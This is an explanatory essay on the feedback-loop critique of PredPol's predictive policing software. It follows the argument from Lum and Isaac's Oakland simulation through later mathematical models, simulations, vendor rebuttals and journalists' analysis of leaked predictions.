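# The reception and influence of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's feedback-loop argument about predictive policing

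## What did Lum and Isaac argue, and what did their Oakland study show?

Predictive policing is the use of statistical software to forecast crime from police data. Person-based systems score individuals for their risk of committing or suffering crime, while place-based systems forecast where and when crime is likely so that departments can send patrols there. One of the largest place-based vendors was PredPol, which grew out of work by the Los Angeles Police Department and researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Its chief executive told Oakland North, a student-run news site in Berkeley, that about 60 American departments were using the software in late 2016 (*Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, 2016).

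In October 2016 the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac published *To predict and serve?*, a short critique of predictive policing software, in *Significance*, a magazine of the Royal Statistical Society. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and found that it would have kept sending police to the neighbourhoods where officers were already recording most of the city's drug crime. Researchers, vendors and city officials have argued about the study ever since.

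Lum and Isaac both worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that uses statistics to study human rights violations. HRDAG traces its origins to 1991, when Patrick Ball started building databases for human rights groups in El Salvador, and it has since worked with truth commissions and international criminal tribunals. Lum was its lead statistician, and Isaac was finishing a doctorate at Michigan State University. Both later took research posts at Google DeepMind, according to their profiles at the Council on Criminal Justice and HRDAG.

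### The argument

HRDAG usually works with lists of deaths that leave many deaths out, and its argument about policing also starts from incomplete records. Lum gave an example in *5 Q's for Kristian Lum*, an interview with New (2017) of the Center for Data Innovation. Suppose a conflict lasts two years and 90% of the victims die in the first year. If a list shows half its deaths in each year, every entry may be true, but anyone who reads the trend from it will wrongly conclude that the killing was steady.

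Lum and Isaac argued that police-recorded crime is not a representative sample of the offences people commit. The evidence for this claim is much older than predictive software, and Isaac collects some of it in *Human in the Loop* (2018), a dissertation whose first chapter retells the Oakland study. In American survey data from 1973 to 2005, police heard about only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Enforcement policy also affects what police record. After New York's police took up "broken windows" policing, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Such arrests by transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003, while those by housing police rose from none in 1994 to 3,769 in 2003. Marijuana smoking itself is unlikely to have moved from the subway to the housing projects on that scale.

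Lum and Isaac next argued that a model trained on skewed records reproduces the skew. Machine learning finds patterns in its training data, and Lum wrote in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* that in police data these are patterns in how police record crime. Lum and Isaac pointed out in a later reply to critics, The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, that leaving race out of the inputs does not solve this, because a neighbourhood's past records already reflect how heavily police patrolled it.

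Finally, they argued that the skew can grow. If a forecast sends extra patrols to an area, and those patrols find offences that police would otherwise have missed, the new records raise the area's predicted crime in the next day's forecast. The article summed up this feedback loop as "selection bias meets confirmation bias". Unlike the other two claims, this one depends on officers recording more crime in a place because the software sent them there.

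Whether they do depends on how an offence gets into the database. Police record discovered incidents because an officer was present to find them, as with most drug possession, and reported incidents because a victim or resident told them, as with most burglaries. Lum and Isaac's article in *Significance* did not divide the Oakland data this way, but later work depends on the distinction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), a mathematical paper on the problem, gives arrest counts as its example of discovered crime. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom co-founded PredPol, accept that a loop may be possible with arrest data. They argue that with reported crime, any reinforcement would favour the places where residents call for help.

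Reported incidents are also a biased sample, though the bias can run the other way. Isaac cites research in which non-white victims were much less likely to report crimes, and a Milwaukee study that found a net loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods after police officers beat Frank Jude. Records built from calls could therefore understate crime in the same streets where heavy patrolling inflates the count of discovered incidents. Lum thought a model trained only on residents' reports would predict where people will ask for the police, which is narrower than predicting where crime happens.

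### PredPol's algorithm

Lum and Isaac could test PredPol because its founders had published their method, which few vendors do. The description is in Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, a 2015 report on trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The model comes from seismology, where researchers use it to describe how one earthquake sets off others. It divides a city into square cells of 150 by 150 metres, or roughly 500 by 500 feet, and calculates a rate of crime for each:

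λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω · exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the predicted rate of crime in cell n at time t, for instance in crimes per day.
- μₙ is the cell's baseline rate. It does not vary with time within the model, and it is high where police have recorded many crimes over the training period.
- tᵢ is the time of a past recorded crime in cell n. The sum Σ runs over all such crimes before time t.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off directly.
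- ω sets how fast the added risk fades.

Each recorded crime immediately raises the cell's rate by θω, and the increase then decays exponentially. With invented values of θ = 0.5 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary today would raise the rate by 0.05 expected burglaries per day. Half of that increase would be gone after about a week, and over all future days it would add half an expected burglary.

The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the crime records by repeating two steps until the values settle. It calculates, for each crime, the probability that the crime belongs to the baseline and the probability that each earlier crime in the cell triggered it. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the parameters. In the trials, it did this at 4 a.m. each day with the previous 365 days of crime reports, ranked the cells by λ, and marked the top 20 as prediction boxes for patrol.

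The formula has no term for police presence. If one cell has forty records because police patrol it nightly, and another has forty because residents reported forty offences, their baselines are the same. Ranking the cells then magnifies any difference in the records. Suppose two cells each see 100 offences a year, of which police record 40 in one and 10 in the other. The first cell's baseline will be about four times as high. If the department can patrol only one cell a day, it will patrol the first every day, rather than the four days in five that would match its share of the records, unless the second has a burst of recent records.

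### The first experiment: the records as they stood

Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys could be used to estimate where it happens without relying on police records. They needed such an estimate to show that the records are skewed, and there is little comparable data for burglary or assault. PredPol did not offer drug forecasts, as its chief executive quickly objected.

The police data were Oakland's crime reports for 2010 and 2011, collected by the civic group OpenOakland. According to HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), the reports included drug incidents with and without an arrest, and about 65% of the incidents concerned possession. Lum and Isaac simplified this description in their article for general readers, so its references to "arrests" may also cover incidents without one.

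For the comparison, Lum and Isaac used a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents built from census data to resemble the real population of each part of the city. They combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a federal survey that shows how drug use varies between demographic groups, to estimate how many drug users lived in each cell. These estimates can serve as a map of drug crime only if offences occur in proportion to the number of users living in a place, an assumption that critics soon questioned.

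The two maps differ a great deal. Estimated drug users live all over Oakland, with higher numbers along International Boulevard, and Isaac attributes most of the variation to population density. Recorded drug crime is mostly in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. The article reported about 200 times more drug arrests in these areas than outside them. Based on the survey estimates, one would expect some concentration near International Boulevard, but far less than a factor of 200.

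Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for each day of 2011. *To Predict and Serve?* (Isaac and Lum 2016), their slides for a talk in October 2016, describes the procedure. The algorithm analyzed the previous six months of police records, half the period used in the Los Angeles trial, to pick out the cells with the highest predicted drug crime. Lum and Isaac marked those cells as targets for extra patrol. They did not alter the Oakland records, so targeting a cell one day did not affect the next day's data.

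When they counted the days each cell had been a target, the map resembled the police records and not the survey estimates. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people classified in the data as neither Black nor white at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. Low-income households would also have received a disproportionate share of the patrols.

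These rates describe exposure to hypothetical patrols, not counts of stops or arrests. Lum and Isaac did not examine whether an officer would have stopped a given person on a street the software flagged.

The result is close to what one should expect, since a model that learns from police records will, if it works, predict more police records of the same kind. HRDAG itself wrote that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from these data, and that the finding was no indictment of PredPol in particular. The study is useful because it estimates the size of the problem in one city, for one type of offence. If Oakland had followed the forecasts to look for drug crime, it would have missed most of the places where the survey suggested drug users lived.

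### The second experiment: adding the feedback

The first run contains no feedback loop, since the patrols in it find nothing. For the second, Lum and Isaac supposed that wherever the algorithm sent police, they would observe 20% more drug crime than the real records showed. They added these extra crimes to the data and let the algorithm train on them in the days that followed. (Isaac's dissertation words the assumption a little differently, as an additional 20% chance of discovering further crimes in a targeted cell on a given day. The difference could matter in a cell with no recorded crime that day, because 20% of zero is still zero.)

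They then tracked the ratio of predicted crime in targeted cells to predicted crime in untargeted cells, with and without the added 20%. With the added 20%, the ratio rose well above its level in the first experiment. The online news outlet Mic described the change as "orders of magnitude" in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, but Isaac later described it only as a significant increase.

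This happens because each added crime immediately raises the cell's rate in the formula by θω and also counts towards the baseline when the software next estimates μ. Both effects help keep the cell among the targets, where its crime count is increased by another 20%. Cells that aren't targeted get no such increase, however much crime occurs there.

Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase. They could not have measured it in Oakland, which had set money aside for PredPol but was not running the software. The second experiment therefore shows how the algorithm responds to records that patrols have inflated, but not whether patrols inflate them or by how much.

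The second experiment's result, however, does not depend on the survey. Its ratio would still rise if the estimates of where drug users live were badly wrong, although the first experiment would then lose its basis for comparison. HRDAG also argued that even a perfectly representative set of records would become unrepresentative once a department acted on the forecasts. This follows if police really do discover extra crime where the forecasts send them.

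Police might record more crime in the cells that the software targets, at least for some offences. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, told Oakland North that an officer sent to a cell by the software has to justify being there, and added, "We probably will find something wrong." Hofer was guessing about police behaviour, but his guess is plausible for drug possession, because a search can create a record of an offence that no resident would have reported. Patrols could have the opposite effect on records of burglary and car theft. Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the algorithm's forecasts in Los Angeles cut the volume of those crimes by an average of 7.4%. If patrols deter more crime than they discover, police will record fewer crimes in targeted cells, and the data would need a reduction instead of the 20% increase that Lum and Isaac applied.

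## How did researchers turn the argument into mathematics, and what did they find?

Lum and Isaac's second experiment did not show whether a feedback loop levels off or continues until every patrol is in the same place. Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and three co-authors studied that question in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, published at a 2018 conference on fairness in computing. They used Lum and Isaac's code and data, but their main results are theorems about a much simpler city.

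### An urn with two colours

The city has two areas, A and B, and one officer. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour. An area with 70% of the balls therefore gets the officer on about 70% of days.

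Ensign and colleagues judged the results against a goal they called effective policing, in which each area's share of the police matches its share of the crime. Not every police chief would accept that goal, since hot spot policing deliberately concentrates patrols. They also assumed, in the software's favour, that officers find crime at its true rate in every area they visit.

Suppose the urn takes in discovered incidents only, and crime is equally common in both areas. The officer finds crime at the same rate everywhere, so each area's colour gains balls in proportion to its patrols, and the split doesn't tend towards 50–50. The long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 40 red and 10 black, A's share will average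 80% and usually land between 70% and 90%, even though A has no more crime than B.

Suppose that a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. From an even start, the next new ball will be B's 11 times in 21, or about 52% of the time. That raises B's share of the balls slightly, which sends the officer to B slightly more often. When B has 90% of the balls, its chance of getting the next new one is about 91%. The chance is always a little above the current share, so the share keeps drifting upwards. Ensign and colleagues proved that it ends at 100%, which leaves A with no patrols even though the difference in crime is only one percentage point.

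However, the proof concerns the very long run. By a rough calculation from the model, B would need about 30 billion times as many records as it started with before its share rose from 50% to 90%. The change is much faster if the crime rates differ more or the department discards old records.

Lum and Isaac worried that software would send police where the records overstate crime. In this theorem, the starting records don't affect the final result. The officer ends up in the area that really does have more crime, and the fault is that the other area gets no police. The abstract's description of police returning to the same neighbourhoods "regardless of the true crime rate" fits the case of equal rates better than this one.

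### Adding residents' reports

Real departments also record reported incidents, which arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. To include them, Ensign and colleagues let each day add reported incidents from both areas, plus discovered incidents from the area the officer visited. The long-run share of patrols in A, written x, then solves a quadratic equation:

w_d · (d_A − d_B) · x(1 − x) + w_r · [r_A(1 − x) − r_B · x] = 0

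- d_A and d_B are the rates at which a visiting officer discovers crime in each area.
- r_A and r_B are the rates at which residents report it.
- w_d and w_r are the weights on discovered and reported incidents, which add up to 1.

They tried the model on the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. The survey-based estimates of drug use gave 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so the first area's true share is 56.7%. They assumed that discovery and reporting both follow these rates, and they weighted discovered and reported incidents equally. Substituting these numbers into the equation and multiplying out gives −0.435x² − 2.82x + 1.845 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is 0.599. The first area would therefore get about 60% of the patrols, compared with 100% when only discovered incidents are used.

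The 60% is calculated from their model; they showed their own simulated results as charts. Their printed formula for the root does not give this figure because it puts a minus sign before the square root, which is correct only when the second area has more discovered crime. With the Oakland areas in this order, the formula gives a share of about −7. Swapping the labels gives 40% for the quieter area, which agrees with the direct solution.

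The same equation shows how much the long-run split of patrols depends on the weights. The table gives the share for Oakland's busiest area, calculated from the model, when it is paired first with the second-busiest area and then with one that Ensign and colleagues picked at random (2.36 incidents a day).

| Weight on reported incidents | Against the second-busiest area | Against the random area |
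|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One-tenth | 78% | 86% |
| One-half | 60% | 66% |
| All (the true share) | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly concluded that reported incidents weaken runaway feedback but cannot entirely remove it. At equal weights, though, the remaining error is three to five percentage points, which few people would call runaway. As Ensign and colleagues themselves suspected, the error is small partly because the model assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

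### The repair

The urn model goes wrong because the department samples one area more than the other but counts the records as if it had sampled both equally. The proposed repair is for the department to discard discovered incidents more often in areas where patrols are more likely. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the department drops 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, each area then contributes the same number of records, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Survey statisticians make a similar correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. The department keeps reported incidents, since patrols do not produce them.

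The repair is wasteful, because in the 90–10 example the department would keep only 18% of what its officers discovered. But it changes only the inputs, so a police department could in principle apply it without access to a vendor's code.

Ensign and colleagues tested the repair on PredPol's published algorithm, using the Oakland records and 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the repair, the patrol shares "fluctuate wildly" from run to run instead of converging on the true share or settling at 100% as in the urn model. With it, they vary around the true share, though with a lot of noise. The collapse to a single area is therefore a result about the urn model, and the evidence on PredPol's algorithm is less clear.

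The repair corrects for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. If they search more people per visit in A than in B, the filtered records will still overstate crime in A. If A's residents call the police less often, the repair does not make up for the missing reports. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged that their repair might fail if reported and discovered incidents do not track true crime, and they cited considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and by type of crime.

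### Amplification or runaway?

Ensign and colleagues presented their work as an explanation of what Lum and Isaac had found, but the two papers make claims of different strength. In the Oakland simulation, as Lum and Isaac describe it, each day's recorded crimes in a targeted cell rose by 20%. If that means 20% of the original records, the increases do not compound, and even a cell targeted every day would have only 1.2 times its original records. In the urn model that counts only discovered incidents, an area without patrols produces no records, and nothing limits how lopsided the totals can become.

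Lum and Isaac reported that the algorithm became "increasingly confident" that most crime was in the targeted cells, which is compatible with a loop that levels off. The algorithm trained on six months of records, so the gap between targeted and untargeted cells should widen for about six months, as days with extra records replace the original ones, and then roughly level off. The one-fifth limit on extra records also makes it hard to explain the "orders of magnitude" that Mic reported.

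Isaac and Lum used milder language in their slides, describing a "slight increase" in discovered crime and biases that are "amplified", and HRDAG wrote that the software "may amplify" existing bias. The term "runaway" came with the urn model. In one version of their abstract, Ensign and colleagues wrote that predictive policing systems "have been empirically shown" to be susceptible to runaway feedback, while the version in the conference proceedings omits "empirically". The evidence for both versions was the Oakland simulation, in which no police officers were actually deployed.

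### When victims report unevenly

The urn model treats residents' reports as the accurate part of the data. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines what happens when those reports are inaccurate. The researchers chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people on whether they have been victims of crime and told the police, and publishes the answers by district. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported ranged from 13% in Usaquén to 33% in districts such as Antonio Nariño.

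They generated six years of simulated crimes to match the survey, then deleted those that victims would not have reported. They fitted a model similar to PredPol's twice, once to all the crimes and once to only the reported ones. Each day's hot spots were the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest predicted crime, which covered about 5.7% of the city.

With data on every crime, the model predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district. With only reported crimes, it predicted 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén, although that district had the city's highest victimization rate. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it predicted 126.1% of the true number. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model would mark it as a hot spot.

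Akpinar and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but often chose the wrong cells within the district. Choosing the right cells would require a reporting rate for each one, and so a separate survey in hundreds of small areas. A simple moving average of past crimes produced much the same errors as the PredPol-style model, so the errors came mostly from the data.

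Their simulation has no feedback loop, because its patrols don't discover any crime. The bias it shows is present from the first day, and Ensign and colleagues' repair would not remove it. Suppose an urn model takes in only residents' reports, and two areas have equal crime. If one had Bogotá's lowest reporting rate and the other its highest, the first would get 28% of the patrols and the second 72%.

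The direction of this bias is hard to predict. In American research that Akpinar and colleagues review, victims were more likely to report assaults by one Black person on another than assaults involving other combinations of races, and neighbourhood poverty had no consistent link with reporting. A city that trains its software on victims' calls could therefore over-police or under-police its minority neighbourhoods.

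### More realistic simulations

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) varied these factors one at a time. In the simulations for FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), police recorded a third of all crimes and were five times as likely to detect a crime where there was a patrol. The first simulation had two districts with equal crime, with 20% of patrols starting in one and 80% in the other. When the department allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the 20–80 split persisted, much as the urn model predicts. When it used naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, all the patrols were in one district after about 40 weeks.

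Naive Bayes did this even when the two districts started with equal crime and equal patrols. In five of ten runs it sent every patrol to the first district, and in the other five to the second, because it magnified random variation in the records. FRA also found that patrols can end up in the district with less crime if crime there is easier to see or residents report far more of it.

FRA's second simulation used an earthquake-style model with 25 neighbourhoods. True crime was the same in all of them, but five had historical crime rates 50% above the rest. After a year, the model's estimates for those five had risen and the others had fallen. The pattern held steady in the second year apart from random fluctuations, so the amplification seems to level off rather than keep growing. The model also exaggerated differences between neighbourhoods when the historical records were perfectly accurate,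 as HRDAG had predicted. FRA cautioned that real officers would question such predictions, and that simulations this simple cannot reflect actual policing.

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues went further and argued that the choice of model can create a biased loop even without biased data. Critics questioned this evidence because the researchers had sent police only to the ten top-ranked areas, and a limited number of patrols might concentrate policing in the same way under any model.

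The share of incidents that police discover outside hot spots may affect the growth of unfairness more than any other factor. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for testing which assumptions drive unfairness over time, and applies it to a policing model adapted from the Bogotá study. Over 2,304 simulated histories, the average disparity between districts in predicted hot spots, relative to the true ones, grew from 0.739% to 21.522%. The discovery rate outside hot spots explained 69% of the variation in how much unfairness grew, while the rate inside them explained about 5%. This suggests sending some patrols outside the predicted areas, although police also discovered fewer incidents in total under the fairer settings. The researchers assumed that police discover 80% to 100% of incidents near hot spots and 20% to 50% elsewhere, and did not check the results against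 any real deployment.

All of these studies examine whether predictive software is biased, but a department that gives it up still needs some way to decide where to send its officers. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with conventional hot spot mapping, which ranks places by the density of past crime. The study used real crime records from Baltimore and simulated 300 days of patrols in eight scenarios. These differed in the number of officers, whether residents reported crimes, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

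PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios, and usually the fairest on average, but its bias tended to grow faster. Inequality between neighbourhoods increased in all eight scenarios with PredPol, in six with maps based on the past month, and in three with maps based on a longer history. The gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods widened in only four of the eight scenarios with PredPol. Where it narrowed, patrols were moving away from the group that had more of them at the start, so a longer run might have shown the gap reopening, with more patrols in the other group's neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues concluded that amplification in realistic data can subside and then return, unlike the steady drift in the urn model.

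The direction of the bias also depended on which crime records were used. With records of aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, as one would expect from Lum and Isaac's work. With records of all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios. This finding calls for caution because Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete list of Baltimore's crimes. If police had already recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods, the simulation would count the excess as real, and the patrols there would appear justified. The researchers also gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and assumed that patrols deter no crime.

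### Predictions that change their own data

Predictive policing is now a standard example in the wider study of performative prediction, in which a model's predictions influence the outcomes or data it is supposed to forecast. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) reviewed 84 works on the subject in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, and they distinguish self-fulfilling loops from self-negating ones. For example, a hospital that predicts which patients will return and gives them extra care may prevent the readmissions it predicted. Predictive policing could produce either kind of loop, depending on whether patrols mainly discover crime or deter it.

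Lum and Isaac's feedback loop requires a change only in crime records, not in crime itself. The most similar example in the review is a bank that learns about repayment only from the people it lent money to. Ensign and colleagues had already compared predictive policing to lending, hiring and parole, where an algorithm also gets feedback only on the people it selects.

By April 2026, the Scopus database also listed 35 citations of Akpinar and colleagues' paper on victims' reports.

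As the argument spread beyond specialists, writers often left out its conditions. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) uses the Oakland study to support a general lesson about training on past data, with automated hiring as the main parallel. It describes the new arrests that feed the loop as arrests police had made, but Lum and Isaac had assumed them. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) teaches PredPol as a case in which an algorithm hardens and enhances existing bias. But it also passes on a good explanation of why a method from seismology might fail in a city: seismographs are everywhere and detect every earthquake, while police officers are only in some places.

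## What have vendors and other defenders answered, and do the answers hold?

### PredPol does not forecast drug crime

Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told Mic in October 2016 that the company left out drug crimes because "these can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". It forecast crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft instead. MacDonald thereby conceded a good deal to Lum and Isaac, who expected problems with drug records for the same reason. He disputed only whether those problems extend to the crimes PredPol did forecast.

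Other defenders added that PredPol does not use arrest data. Lum replied in HRDAG's FAQ that the Oakland data were also crime reports, very similar to the data PredPol uses. Lum also argued that arrests and residents' reports are both skewed, so swapping one for the other doesn't solve the problem.

The Bogotá simulation showed that Lum is right about the skew. But a feedback loop also requires patrols to add records, and most burglary reports arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. In the urn model, mixing in such reports stopped all the patrols from ending up in one area. PredPol's choice of crimes therefore partly addresses the feedback loop but doesn't correct the skew.

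PredPol's description of its own practice was also incomplete. Lum and Isaac pointed out in The Appeal that the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, had offered over $1.2 million in prizes for crime forecasts. One category was "street crime", which included drugs, gambling and prostitution. A team led by PredPol's co-founder George Mohler won several prizes. Hamden, Connecticut, had asked PredPol and its competitors to bid for a contract to predict gang activity and drug crime. Police in Kent had used PredPol to forecast nuisance crimes, which also depend heavily on officers' discretion.

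The contest and the Hamden request show that there was demand for drug forecasts, but not that PredPol supplied any. Better evidence came in 2021, when journalists at the news sites The Markup and Gizmodo obtained millions of the company's predictions. The Markup counted nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald answered that the company advised departments to exclude such offences but that departments made their own decisions, which means that at least one customer did not follow the advice.

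### The study was hypothetical

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, raised a more careful objection in *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race*, published in The Appeal. Responding to a *New York Times* op-ed that cited the Oakland study, he called the study hypothetical because Oakland did not use PredPol and PredPol did not use data on drug crimes or arrests.

The same article accepts that systems built on crime reports will focus police on poor communities of colour and might make over-policing worse, so Ferguson was not defending the software. Ferguson worried that companies can easily rebut critics who get the details wrong, and saw a more urgent danger in Chicago's "heat list", a person-based system that did use arrests.

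Lum and Isaac answered that Oakland had approved $158,400 over two years to buy PredPol before the police dropped the plan. This shows the scenario was realistic, but Ferguson's description of the study is still accurate, because no Oakland patrol ever followed the forecasts.

### Drug users' homes are a poor guide to drug crime

People do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live could be a poor guide to where drug crime happens. HRDAG replied that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs, and that most of the Oakland incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near a person's home.

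The reply is reasonable but has little evidence behind it. The two studies HRDAG cites on this point are about the social settings of marijuana smoking and how young women start using heroin. Dealing may well be concentrated in a few streets, which would make part of the difference between Lum and Isaac's two maps real. But it would have to be very concentrated to explain why recorded drug crime was about 200 times higher in some areas than in others. The objection does not affect the feedback experiment, which did not rely on the survey.

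### Police bias could mean too little policing

PredPol's other co-founder, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, made a less familiar argument about burglary and assault in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018). He starts by assuming that officers are biased against some group. When the suspect belongs to that group, they will tend to exaggerate the offence, for instance by recording a trespass as a burglary. When the victim does, they will tend to play the offence down, and may record a burglary as vandalism or discourage the victim from filing a report.

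Exaggerated records raise a neighbourhood's forecast, and missing ones lower it. Because police learn of most property crimes from the public, Brantingham hypothesizes that bias more often hides crime against minorities than inflates it. If so, the software would send too few patrols to their neighbourhoods.

Brantingham also ran simulations to see how much bias in the data it takes to change the PredPol model's estimates. Starting with a series of 620 crimes in one location, Brantingham randomly deleted or added crimes, in amounts from 2% to 20% of the total, and estimated the model's parameters again. As expected, deletions lowered the baseline rate and additions raised it. Most changes were no larger than the variation between unbiased runs until deletions reached about 20% or additions passed 5%.

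These thresholds are less reassuring than they look. Random variation raises the forecast in some cells and lowers it in others, whereas a bias against one neighbourhood pushes all its cells in the same direction. Brantingham acknowledged that purely random errors are unrealistic and that the results might differ if bias acted on clusters of crimes, as it does in Lum and Isaac's simulation. Real distortions can also be much larger. The share of crimes that victims reported ranged from 13% to 33% across Bogotá's districts. The 20% that Lum and Isaac added to targeted cells is four times the level at which Brantingham saw "greater cause for concern".

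In the article, Brantingham cites federal survey data that work against the defence. White victims in the survey were less likely to report crimes than Black or Latino victims, though Isaac cited research that found the opposite. If the federal data are right, records based on victims' reports will understate crime in white neighbourhoods, and the software will send too many patrols elsewhere even if every officer is unbiased.

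### The founders' test in Los Angeles

Brantingham and Mohler also went back to the Los Angeles field trial with the criminologist Matthew Valasik and examined whom the police had arrested. Their article discloses that Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a human analyst independently chose 20 prediction boxes per shift, and a random draw decided whose map the officers received. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. Their commanders encouraged them to spend spare time in the boxes. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, but Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests for every type of offence.

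The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ detectably between algorithm days and analyst days. The p-value was about 0.70, which means chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 70% of the time. Total arrests in each division were not significantly higher on algorithm days either.

Inside the prediction boxes, arrests roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the locations. Brantingham and colleagues attributed this to its choosing places with more crime, and they checked by dividing arrests by recorded crimes:

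| Division | Arrests per crime, analyst's boxes | Arrests per crime, algorithm's boxes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% | 0.009 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% | 0.34 |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% | 0.75 |

By this measure, the algorithm's boxes did not have more arrests than expected for the amount of crime in them. But the calculation depends on recorded crime being a fair measure of actual crime, which Lum and Isaac dispute.

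The trial is reasonable evidence that replacing these analysts with this algorithm did not much change the ethnic mix of arrests. The division-wide comparison is a weak test of this, because the boxes covered only 0.4% to 1.3% of each division's area and most arrests probably had nothing to do with them. The comparison within the boxes is more relevant, and it also showed no detectable difference by ethnicity (p about 0.40).

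The Los Angeles comparison is much weaker evidence on whether predictions inherit bias from police records. According to Mohler and colleagues, the analysts there worked mainly from maps of the past seven days' crime, while the algorithm used the past 365 days. If police records overstated crime in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, officers following either map would go there, and the comparison would show no difference.

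The design also could not reveal a feedback loop. Each division switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days, and every new crime report went into the same database. If patrols on Monday led to extra records, the analyst saw them on Tuesday and the algorithm trained on them too. A loop that built up over months would have affected both kinds of day. To detect one, researchers would need to assign whole areas to either the algorithm or another method and track the crime records from each area for a long time, preferably alongside a survey of victims.

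The doubling of arrests also doesn't measure how much extra crime patrols discover, a number Lum and Isaac had to assume. It comes from comparing two sets of places that police were patrolling, rather than the same places with and without patrols.

Brantingham and colleagues listed several limits. Arrest data leave out stops and searches, and the trial cannot show whether arrests in Los Angeles were already biased. They restricted their conclusion to a model that uses reports of a few property crimes, and wrote that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department used the method for discretionary crimes or arrests. PredPol's founders and its critics therefore disagree little about drug crime.

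### The predictions that PredPol sold

Until 2021, outsiders could not study the predictions that police departments actually received. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) describes how Dhruv Mehrotra, then a data journalist at Gizmodo, found nearly eight million of them on an unprotected cloud server. Ferguson, who had called the Oakland study hypothetical, said in The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that nobody had done such an analysis before.

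The journalists kept 5.9 million predictions from 38 American cities and counties, made between February 2018 and January 2021. They matched each prediction to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then compared the residents of the most-targeted 5% of block groups with the residents of the whole jurisdiction. Lum and Isaac were among the outside experts who reviewed a draft of the method.

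In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall, and in 27 they had a higher proportion of low-income households. In 28, the least-targeted block groups were whiter than average. In one block group of 1,810 residents in Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol predicted an assault or a vehicle burglary 12,187 times in less than two years.

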